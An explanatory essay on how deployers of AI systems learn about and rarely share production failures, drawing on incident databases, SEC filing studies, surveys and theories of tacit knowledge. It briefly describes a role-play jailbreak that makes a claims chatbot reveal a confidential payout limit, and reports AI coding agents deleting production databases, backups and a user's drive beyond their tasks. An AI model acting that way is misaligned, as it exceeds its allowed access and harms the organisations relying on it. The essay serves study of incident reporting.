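# Why deployers rarely share what they learn about AI failures in production

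## What deployers learn when an AI system fails

Hospitals, insurers, banks and government offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) in their daily work, and many buy their model from a company that also supplies it to many others. The company tests the model before release, mostly under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that such tests miss things because people use a system in more ways than a test can cover and because the same input can produce a different output each time. Organisations that use AI therefore run into faults that nobody found in testing, and they have few settled ways of telling one another about them. The institute consulted about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and one participant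 asked, "How do we share incidents across the industry to collectively improve?"

### Providers, deployers and kinds of trouble

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool is a deployer, and the tool's maker is a provider. A company can be both, as when a developer uses its own AI agents for its own engineering work.

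"Flaw" is the broadest term for something wrong with a system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults, uses the term for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy. The policy need not be written down, and harm need not have followed. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, though laws and databases differ on what counts. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

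In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) describes a failure in a personal assistant that he built and operates using large language models. Each night the assistant collected notes and looked for patterns in them. A malformed character in some scraped text broke a request, and the server returned an error message. A logging function then put that message where the next step expected notes. The last model in the chain used the error messages to write a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to the company that hosts AI models. The assistant delivered the analysis as a routine digest, without triggering an alarm.

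The flaw, a path by which error messages could pass for notes, existed before that night. Wu describes no harm from the false digest, so the event was not an incident. There is a fair case for calling it a near miss, because the same text would have done damage if the reader had relied on it and moved a business off the platform. But somebody has to judge how close the harm came, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the border between near miss and incident among the field's unsettled questions.

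### Drift, jailbreaks and silent errors

Drift is a change in a system's accuracy over time caused by changes in its inputs, its surroundings or the underlying model. It can happen even when no one has changed the software. A model that sorts home-insurance claims well in a dry year may do worse after a season of floods because the claims now describe different damage.

Changes to the model itself are harder for a deployer to see. Customers' software usually calls a hosted model by name, and the provider can replace the model without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documents how the Chinese company DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek listed those releases publicly. Customers cannot count on other providers to disclose such changes. Eight of the nine providers in the study keep public release notes,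 but the notes record launches and prices much more consistently than changes in how an existing model behaves.

A deployer can partly protect itself by requesting a dated version of a model, which all nine providers offer. But providers retire old versions, and they can change the safety filters, standing instructions or hardware around a model without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for any kind of unannounced change from the outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve their models) and recorded each model's probabilities for the first fragment of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the endpoint has changed. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint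 per year, and none on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied to the researchers' questions that they could not share details.

This test is cheap to run and very sensitive, but it cannot show what changed or whether anybody's work got worse. Finding that out requires giving the model a task. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 coding prompts to seven of Anthropic's Claude models. Code for database queries and log-ins kept working from model to model, but tasks that required a strict data format often failed. For example, one model wrapped its output in extra material, and another returned JavaScript when the prompt required Python. Some of these errors would not bother a person but would stop a billing program that reads the output automatically. The researchers ran each prompt by hand and only three to five times,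 so their result shows that such failures happen but gives little idea how often.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its rules forbid. Suppose a company's customer chatbot is told never to reveal the limit below which the company pays claims without inspection. A customer asks the chatbot to play a trainer briefing new staff, and the chatbot reveals the limit. The company now has the exact wording of the jailbreak, the account that sent it, and perhaps a run of later claims just under the limit. The model's provider may also filter the same traffic, but its filters look for content that is harmful in general, and this limit is sensitive only to the company that set it.

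Silent errors are wrong outputs that look correct and trigger no alarm. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that serves language models, contrasts them with "loud" failures such as crashes, which set off alerts and so get fixed. When the software fails silently, it still returns the standard success code and passes every health check.

Some of the best measurements of AI failures come from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a census of three commercial scribes in which 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, and so has a commercial interest in the result. Still, three earlier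 audits by other teams also found many errors, and in each audit more than half were omissions.

Fox and colleagues then asked whether a second model could catch what the first left out. They built pairs of notes that differed by a single error and checked how often an automated judge scored the flawed note lower, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing one, probably because an omission leaves no text to point to. Results improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note, but even the better of two such methods found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

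In Wu's assistant, 22 silent failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70% of such failures came to light because a person read the output and thought it looked wrong. His 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of them. This is partly a result of how he chose his cases, since a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent failure. His figures also come from one system with one owner. In a study of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans reported 38.3% of the failures and automated monitors reported the rest. Even at that lower rate, much of the detection depends on someone who knows what the output should look like.

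### What the deployer can see

The person who notices an AI failure in production usually works for the deployer. In *Recital 93*, a paragraph of the AI Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators call deployers of high-risk systems "best placed" to understand how a system will be used, because they know the setting and the people affected. Rao and colleagues write that developers do not know how customers use a model unless a deployer watches and tells them.

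The deployer already knows who reads the system's output, how carefully they read it, and what happens next. A sentence missing from the output matters much more if nobody opens the original file than if the reader always does. The deployer also has its own documents, with their own vocabulary and gaps, which no general test contains.

Above all, a deployer often has the correct answer or can work it out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) shows how useful this is. It cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. To find an omission, a checker has to read the whole record, decide which facts matter and see whether the summary includes them. Lin and colleagues trained their checker on 5,000 past hospital admissions, using what doctors had included in their own summaries as the guide to what matters. In a blinded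 review of 25 admissions, two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from its flags, compared with 3.3 from a method that relied on a language model's rating of importance. The improvement came from the hospital's archive. The researchers have published their code but cannot publish the notes, which may contain protected health information.

Finally, the deployer is closest to the eventual harm and sees it through complaints, reversed decisions and patients who come back. It does not see all of the harm, because people who never learn that a summary was wrong do not complain.

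When an AI system fails, the deployer mostly lacks information about the cause. Chishti and colleagues point out that a retrained model, a new safety policy, a change in the serving software and ordinary randomness can all look the same to the deployer. The provider has a record of what it changed and when, and it may hear from other customers. Each party therefore has about half of the explanation, but the provider can't use its half until it learns that there is a failure to explain.

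### An insurer and its missing exclusions

A hypothetical insurer illustrates how these pieces fit together. Insurance is a realistic setting, since *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, uses an internal claims-processing pipeline as an example of AI that a single organisation controls.

The insurer uses a model from an outside provider to summarise claims for its handlers. A good summary mentions any policy exclusion that applies, such as a clause that denies cover for a house left empty for more than 60 days. The model leaves out an exclusion in 2% of summaries. Then the provider updates the model without announcing it, and the share rises to 3%. A claims handler notices after six weeks. An engineer changes the prompt, the standing instruction for how to write a summary, and the share falls again, but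 nobody writes up what happened.

This is drift, because the error rate rose when the model was updated, and the errors are silent, since each faulty summary reads well. At 1,000 summaries a week, the update adds ten faulty ones a week, or 60 over the six weeks, on top of the 120 that would have occurred anyway. The same flaw causes a near miss if a handler checks the policy and finds the exclusion in time, and an incident if the insurer approves a claim, discovers the exclusion and demands the money back from a family that has already paid a builder.

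A rise from 2% to 3% is also very hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test (at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm), the insurer would have to check about 3,800 summaries from before the update and 3,800 from after it, each against the full policy. A reviewer who checked 100 a week would need 38 weeks for the second batch alone. The handler took six weeks, so she can hardly have measured a rate. She more likely saw the same clause missing from several files and knew from experience that it belonged there.

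### Five possible recipients

Only two people know about the missing exclusions. They know a symptom, roughly when it started, and a prompt that helped. Five kinds of recipient could use this information.

Colleagues could reopen the claims from those six weeks, check the insurer's other tools that run on the same model, and turn the episode into a permanent test. Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write down what a model must do (here, name every exclusion that applies), test for it, and refuse an update that fails. Deployers may be unable to refuse an update if the model changes unannounced, but a regular test would at least catch the failure in less than six weeks. Wu's records suggest that such checks are worthwhile. He corrected a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others, because he had recorded the lesson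 only by correcting that one file. None of the mistakes for which he built automatic checks had recurred by the end of his study.

The provider is the only recipient that can fix the cause. It could look up what it changed that week, reproduce the fault and correct it for every customer. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, how the customer accessed it and the location, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name. The provider would also want examples, and the insurer's examples are claim files full of personal details. Recipients of such reports do not pass them on by default, so telling the provider does not mean that anyone else finds out.

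A closed group of peers, such as insurers that use the same model, could search their own summaries for the same gap. If three of them found a sudden increase in the same week, the model would be a much more likely cause than any one insurer's prompt. They could also split the counting, with six insurers each checking roughly 640 summaries before and after the update to reach a total that one would struggle to reach alone. That number is approximate because their policies and prompts differ and the fault may not affect them equally.

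A public authority has powers that the insurer lacks. A financial regulator could put the question to every insurer it supervises, press the provider for its record of changes, and require firms to review the affected claims. If reports from several sectors reached the same office, its staff might also connect the missing exclusions with a hospital's summaries that had begun to omit allergies after the same update. That would require people to report small faults as well as disasters.

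Publishing a failure reaches everyone the other routes miss. Policyholders could ask for a decision to be reviewed, researchers could count and compare failures, and a law firm that uses the model for contracts could learn that it drops exceptions. The risk of publishing depends on the kind of failure. Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to other attackers, so there is good reason to tell the provider first, and Longpre and colleagues complain that people often post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. A report that a model has been dropping exclusions is much less useful to a fraudster.

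## What incident databases and company filings show

The insurer's missing exclusions could become public in two ways. A policyholder might tell a newspaper, and someone who collects AI failures might add the story to a database. Or the insurer, if it has outside shareholders, might mention the episode in the reports it files for them. Researchers have counted both database entries and company disclosures. The numbers are small and easy to misread because each study counts something slightly different.

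### Three databases and how they fill

The AI Incident Database is one of the largest public collections of AI failures. Its founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where shared accident records have helped to make flying safer. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), anyone can submit a news story through a web form, and an editor reviews it before adding it. The most frequent submitters are current and former editors. The database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, and a contributor needs only a plausible argument that harm occurred. The collection therefore includes near misses and allegations as well as established incidents. The editors have no power to investigate an event as an air-accident board would.

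Editors of the AI Incident Database file all the stories about one event under a single number and record who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. Several classification schemes sort the incidents by kind and severity, but their coverage is incomplete. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) looked for existing severity ratings for 307 incidents and found them for only 40. Their copy of the database, dated 27 July 2026, held 1,597 incidents. By September, the numbering on the database's front page had reached 1697.

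What an incident database contains depends partly on where its editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reviews the 109 incident numbers added between February and April 2026. During those months he searched news and fact-checking services in the Balkans and found many older cases that earlier searches had missed, such as fake medical advertisements from 2024. He describes collection as "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

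The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts public submissions, which editors review. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined it with the AI Incident Database in September 2026, merged the duplicates and counted 2,872 incidents since 2016. At most about 1,700 of these can have come from the AI Incident Database, so more than a thousand must appear only in the AIAAIC Repository. Some of that difference may come from scope, since the AIAAIC Repository includes controversies, which need not involve harm.

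The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offers its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to policymakers as evidence. The monitor groups news reports about the same event and labels each group as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm), an update on an earlier event, or unrelated. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* described the monitor in 2025 as mostly automated and growing by about 330 reports a month. Allmendinger and colleagues took 6,129 incidents from it, more than twice as many as they took from the other two collections combined.

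Automated collection gives the OECD's monitor many entries, but some describe no failure. In 2026 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and governance specialists, polled European companies and found that most could not quickly stop a malfunctioning AI system or explain why it had failed. News coverage of the poll became a monitor entry titled *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption*. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, "no actual harm or incident is reported," but the story is classed as a hazard because weak governance could lead to harm later. That is a defensible reading of the definition, but the entry is also tagged for economic harm and harm to human rights, even though it describes no event and no particular AI system. Because the monitor's total includes entries like this, it is not a count of failures. Allmendinger and colleagues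 avoided this problem by first having a language model check each story for harm that had actually occurred and for an AI system that had contributed to it.

### What an engineer can learn from an entry

Incident 1424 in the AI Incident Database concerns DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. In a one-line summary, Atherton writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly deleted the organisation's production infrastructure, database and snapshots (backup copies) through Terraform. Terraform is a tool that builds and removes cloud systems from written instructions.

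An engineer at another company can learn a fair amount from that line, including which agent was involved and which tool it acted through. The most useful detail is that the agent could reach the backups, because she can respond the same afternoon by keeping one copy where the agent's credentials don't work. If she reads on, she finds incident 1469, in which an agent in the code editor Cursor reportedly deleted the production database of the company PocketOS while working on a task in the staging environment used for testing. Google's Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire drive while clearing a cache. Three products from three companies failed in a similar way within one batch of entries, so she has good reason to think that changing vendors won't solve the problem.

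Someone trying to learn from an incident entry would want to know what the agent had been told to do, which version of the model was running, whether it asked for permission, and whether somebody approved the request without reading it. In the PocketOS case, they would also want to know how an agent working on a test task got access to the real database. An entry's fields cover the people and organisations involved, the date and the sources, but not the model version or logs, although the developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted asked for that kind of detail. Any further information depends on what a journalist or the victim chose to include in the linked stories. Entries also don't record how many companies gave an agent the same access and had no trouble.

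Richards and colleagues mention an exception, the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. A researcher used the public reports to identify 24 separate sources of risk, some of them organisational and cultural. He could do this because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Almost no other incident in the database has such a report.

The database's editors have looked for public responses from the companies involved, and since 2023 they have tagged any they find. By March 2025, 48 of the 962 incidents had a tagged response. A response counts if the company acknowledges the incident, even if it doesn't explain what went wrong.

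### Which failures become news

Chincholikar and Chawla explain that a failure enters their data only if it attracts publicity, the resulting record names an organisation, and that organisation is a company listed in the United States. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 398 named only individuals or generic actors such as "scammers", 400 named organisations that they could not identify with enough confidence, and 243 involved private companies. After they also removed foreign and delisted companies, 307 incidents remained.

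The publicity filter matters most for deployers because it skews the record as well as shrinking it. It favours failures that are sudden or strange, and failures whose victims know what happened to them. One entry from September 2026 concerns an AI scribe that reportedly wrote in an Australian patient's medical record that she took psychedelic mushrooms. She found out, and the national broadcaster ran the story. Scribes' frequent omissions are less likely to become public, because a patient is much less likely to notice a missing sentence than a false claim about drug use. Drift is even harder to turn into a story. A newspaper is unlikely to report that an insurer's error rate has risen from 2% to 3%, even if someone at the insurer has measured it.

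The record also leans towards deliberate misuse. Scams, deepfakes and other malicious uses make up 43% of the 9,001 incidents Allmendinger and colleagues collected. In the batch Atherton describes, synthetic-media fraud was the largest group, with 22 entries, while seven entries involved agents and workflow tools that went wrong in ordinary use.

Four technology companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, account for 238 of the 307 incidents involving listed companies in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample. The company had both developed and deployed the system in 222 incidents, and had merely operated someone else's system in 14. Organisations that buy a model from a provider, such as hospitals and insurers, are very common deployers but barely appear in this sample. The findings about company filings therefore mostly concern developers that run their own products.

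### What counts as material

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mainly an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and "current" reports on important events as they happen (Form 8-K). The annual report must describe the company's material risks, and the company can face legal liability if its statements are materially false or misleading.

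A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities. For an uncertain event, materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how large it would be. The Supreme Court set out these rules in decisions in 1976 and 1988.

The insurer example shows that a failure can do serious harm and still be immaterial under this test. Suppose the 60 extra faulty summaries lead the insurer to approve six claims it should have refused, at $20,000 each, and it never gets the money back. If its yearly profit is $500 million, the $120,000 loss is 0.024% of profit, and no sensible investor would trade on it. If the insurer does demand the money back, a family may suddenly owe $20,000. That could be a disaster for them, but their loss is immaterial under this test unless it leads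 to something like a large lawsuit or a fine.

Allmendinger and colleagues call this standard financial materiality. Its defenders argue that harm to outsiders eventually costs the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, so companies will end up disclosing it under a rule written for investors. Critics want companies to report serious effects on other people even if the company never loses money, a standard known as impact materiality. European sustainability rules require both, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

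### 1,901 incidents and the filings around them

Allmendinger and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from the defenders' argument. They matched their 9,001 incidents with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They excluded most incidents, 6,771 of them because no company involved files with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not an SEC registrant in the study, appears in more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had a filing from before the event and another from after it.

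The researchers used a language model to sort both the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages. For each incident, the researchers then checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk, and whether it disclosed the type in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

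| | Type already disclosed before the incident | Type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned of harmful AI content in its filings, so the incident counts as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. That incident counts as missed because Alphabet's filings had no matching warning before or after it.

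The test for "covered" is generous, because a company that once wrote that its AI might produce inaccurate output gets credit for disclosing every inaccurate output that follows. When the researchers checked a sample of covered incidents, almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole or on a sentence about a different system. The 50% of incidents that count as disclosed is therefore an upper limit.

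Disclosure varied greatly by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of the 796 system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack. The rate was 2% for the 169 social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and concentration of power. Some matches could be due to chance if companies simply list the risks that everybody talks about. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. Chance alone would have produced prior disclosure for 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms, compared with actual rates of 62% and 1%. Chance could therefore explain much of the rate for system failures but not the rate for social harms.

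Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to whether anyone can make the company pay. Victims of a crash or a data leak can sue, but a harm such as a weaker press has no obvious plaintiff. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study looked only at what companies wrote. It did not measure what the incidents cost them, so some of the incidents they left out may have been expensive.

Disclosure appears to have improved, with the missed share falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But very little of this looks like companies learning from their own failures. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Only 6% of these followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. The researchers also found that 94% occurred in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies seem to have started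 writing about AI risk because public discussion of AI had grown. After 746 of the 845 covered incidents, the company either left the relevant passage unchanged or changed it without adding anything about that type of risk.

According to the study's most quoted figure, companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves, which is 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents. In each of the 33, the company described the event in an SEC filing, 27 times in a current report and six times in an annual or quarterly one. A blog post, an apology to customers or a private report to a regulator would not count. The other 1,868 incidents were also public, since all of them were already in a public database. The figure measures how often listed companies tell their investors, in formal filings, about AI incidents that the press has mostly reported already. It does not cover incidents that never became public.

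Deployers were less likely than providers to have disclosed the type of risk before an incident. Companies had done so in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, 38% where they provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. In December 2018, an automated machine deployed by Amazon punctured a can of bear repellent in a New Jersey warehouse, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports from before and after the accident do not mention any harm from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single accident may be too small to be material at a company of Amazon's size, and that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products.

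### The incidents that companies do describe

Chincholikar and Chawla applied a stricter test. For each of 307 incidents at 21 companies, they searched a year of filings for the specific event. They found four of the incidents (1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 3.3%). In three more cases, the filing reported a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly identifying the incident. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three, so the researchers treat the total of seven (2.3%) as an upper bound. The result is somewhat reassuring because it is close to the 1.7% in Allmendinger and colleagues' larger study, but both studies draw on the AI Incident Database and would share its biases.

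For 278 of the remaining 300 incidents, the company's filings contained general language about the same kind of technology or harm. Only 84 of those passages matched both. An investor could therefore read a lot about AI risk in these filings without learning that the incidents had happened.

Two of the four clear disclosures involved very large sums. Zillow, an American property company, reported charges of about $304 million when it closed its algorithm-driven business of buying and reselling homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment after the suspension of Cruise, its self-driving car company. A third disclosure appeared because of a named lawsuit against Meta. Investors learned of these failures through the usual reporting of losses and litigation, and would probably have learned of a costly failure unrelated to AI in the same way. The sample also included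 57 incidents of generative-AI error, the category closest to the insurer's faulty summaries, but no company identified any of them in its filings.

Chincholikar and Chawla suggest, only as a hypothesis for later work, that filings are more likely to discuss an incident when the company only deployed the AI system than when it only developed it. Of the seven incidents that a filing described or connected to a lawsuit or investigation, two came from the 14 deployer-only cases and none from the 58 developer-only cases. This difference is no longer statistically significant if either of the two deployer cases is reclassified. It also seems to contradict the finding that deployers are less likely to warn of a risk in advance.

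British evidence, which counts annual reports, points the same way. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) had a language model read the AI-related passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies, published from 2020 to early 2026. The model marked a past, specific harm caused by AI in seven reports, a figure that is often repeated. Because the model had wrongly applied that label to 40 passages in an earlier trial, the researchers read all the marked passages themselves and found that only four reports described a real incident. Neither count gives the share of incidents that companies disclosed, because many of the reports came from companies that may have had no incident, or no AI, in that year.

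The share of British reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports described both a specific mechanism and concrete controls or targets. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise among more than 7,000 US companies, from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, and also judged many of the statements generic. Jaworski and Sutton think the near-absence of reported harm almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents, not how often incidents occur.

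### What executives say in surveys

AI failures appear common when executives are asked about them directly. *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, reports that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year. BSI polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets and seven sectors for this programme of research. The 75% figure comes from a companion report, *The cost of AI failure*, and BSI presents it as a headline without the question's wording or a definition of "failure" beside it. Respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot that gave a customer a wrong refund, or a pilot project that never worked. BSI, which sells certification and training, also reports in the same headline box that only 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme.

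In September 2026, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership team in the previous year. In its announcement, IBM counts agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions driven by AI and security breaches as incidents, so the term includes events that harmed nobody. IBM sells AI systems and advice on governing them, so it benefits if large companies believe they need more of both.

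A survey can be accurate even when its sponsor has an interest in the result, but the choice of question matters because a broad question produces a large number. But the IBM figure also leaves out every failure that never reached senior leadership, like the insurer's, and every failure that nobody noticed.

### Why the two kinds of figure do not make a rate

Comparing the surveys' 75% or 80% with the filings studies' 1% or 2% doesn't show that companies hide nearly all their AI failures, because the surveys count organisations that had at least one failure and the filings studies count incidents. Suppose 800 of 1,000 companies had a failure and ten failures became public. The public saw 1.25% of the failures if each of the 800 companies had exactly one, but 0.025% if each had fifty. The survey result would be 80% in both cases.

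The populations also differ. IBM's respondents work for large organisations in Europe and the Gulf and described a single year. The SEC studies cover several years of filings by companies that file in the United States, and most of their incidents come from a few large technology firms. These studies start from incidents already in a public database, so their percentages cover only the step from public knowledge to formal disclosure. Neither kind of study measures the earlier step, from a failure inside a deployer to any public trace, which matters most here. To measure it, researchers would need internal logs from a sample of deployers and would have to search public sources for each logged failure.

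The surveys do support a weaker conclusion, that most failures at deployers probably go unrecorded, though nobody knows how large that majority is. Four-fifths of IBM's sample is about 2,580 executives. If only one in ten of them had in mind an event that the AI Incident Database would accept, that would still make around 258 events in one year, from one group of respondents in eight countries. The database added 109 incident numbers from the whole world in three months, many for older events, and only seven concerned agents or workflow tools that failed at ordinary tasks. Some of the executives may work for the same organisation, and some may exaggerate, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

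### Silence that breaks no rule

A company may leave an incident out of its filings without doing anything wrong. The simplest reason is that the incident wasn't material, as with the insurer's $120,000. The company may also have had little to do with it. In 14 of Chincholikar and Chawla's 307 cases, the company had only hosted content or activity by others, and in eight the record merely mentioned the company. During the period they studied, the United States had no general duty to report AI incidents, although it did require companies to report material cyber-attacks. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

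American law also penalizes misleading statements more readily than silence. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the disclosure, though the SEC can still enforce those rules. A company takes a greater risk if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had done this with the misuse of user data. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore treat their "missed" incidents as an absence of disclosure, not as violations.

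This applies only to companies with public investors. A public hospital, a town council or a family-owned insurer files nothing with the SEC, whatever its AI system does.

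## Tacit knowledge and failures that are never written down

An organisation can report a failure only if somebody there can describe it. At the insurer, neither the claims handler who noticed the missing exclusions nor the engineer who changed the prompt wrote anything down. Some people generalise from cases like this and argue, partly correctly, that most of what deployers know about AI failures is tacit and too hard to pass on, so deployers would share very little even if they had nothing to fear from lawyers, competitors or journalists. But people use "tacit" for several different obstacles, and some of them would take ten minutes to remove.

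### Unsayable, unwritten and local knowledge

The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that there are things we "know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even believe a wrong account of it. Polanyi explained this by separating what a person attends to from what she relies on. The cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small movements, and she could no longer ride if she concentrated fully on them. He thought expert recognition works the same way. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but they can't use these lists until they have practised at the bedside.

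Some of the claims handler's knowledge is tacit in this sense. When the summary of a claim for a flooded house seems short on detail, she might struggle to say which mix of property, season and policy wording made her open the file. Polanyi thought an observer could identify many parts of a skill by studying it, but he believed the list would always be incomplete and a learner would still have to discover how the parts fit together.

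The engineer's knowledge is merely unwritten. She knows which line of the prompt she changed, on what day, and what it said before. She could put this in an email, but the problem has gone away and she has other work. (Companies sometimes also decide on legal advice not to write things down.)

Other knowledge is written down but makes sense only inside the firm. Suppose the engineer does leave the note "moved the EX block above loss history in v14, fixes the thin ones". A colleague who works on the same prompt will understand it. Expanding the abbreviations would help another insurer only a little, because its own prompt may have no such block.

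### Why information is costly to move

The innovation researcher Eric von Hippel proposed a broader concept, stickiness, that covers all of these cases. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Information may be sticky because it is tacit, because there is a lot of it, because the recipient lacks the background to use it, or because its owner charges for access.

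Harry Collins quotes a scientist on the difficulty of copying a gravitational-wave detector. The original builder may forget to mention that his technician always weighs down the glued parts with a copy of *Physical Review*, which could determine whether the copy works. The builder could easily describe this detail, but he leaves it out because he doesn't know it matters. Similarly, a deployer describing an AI failure may not think to mention that its claim files arrive as scanned pages with the exclusions in a footer.

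Von Hippel also describes his study with Marcie Tyre of 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards. Engineers drove two to three hours between the factory where a machine had failed and the laboratory that had developed it. The work moved between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and as many as seven times. No single fact from the factory was very hard to send, but the engineers could not tell which facts they needed until they started investigating. An insurer and its model provider face the same difficulty, and the insurer's claim files are also confidential.

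Such transfers can be expensive even when both sides cooperate. Von Hippel cites David Teece's 1977 study of 26 international technology projects, in which passing on and absorbing the know-how accounted for an average of 19% of total costs, ranging from 2% to 59%. Those projects transferred entire production methods, so a two-page failure report should cost proportionally less to share.

Useful knowledge often fails to spread even between units of one company. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) analysed 122 transfers of good practice within eight companies. The main barriers were that recipients often lacked the background to use what they received, that the two units had a difficult relationship, and that nobody was sure why the practice worked, which he called causal ambiguity. These barriers mattered more than motivation, which managers usually blamed.

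The insurer faces severe causal ambiguity. Its error rate seemed to fall after the engineer changed the prompt, but the provider may have corrected the model in the same week, or the handler may have received fewer difficult claims. If the insurer recommended its new prompt to others, it might be recommending a change that had no effect.

Szulanski found that knowledge can be hard to transfer even between departments of the same company, which rarely sue each other or compete for the same customers. This suggests that legal protection and trust between firms would not be enough to ensure that knowledge spreads. But his study has two limits as evidence about AI failures. It covered transfers that companies had undertaken, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge that nobody ever offered. It also covered successful practices, and employees have additional reasons to keep quiet about mistakes.

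### Errors that nobody comes to know about

Tacit knowledge is at least knowledge. If nobody notices that the insurer's summaries have got worse, then nobody has anything to put into words.

The insurer could look for small changes by counting errors. Let p₁ be the error rate before an update and p₂ the rate after it. The number of summaries that the insurer has to check in each period is roughly

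n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

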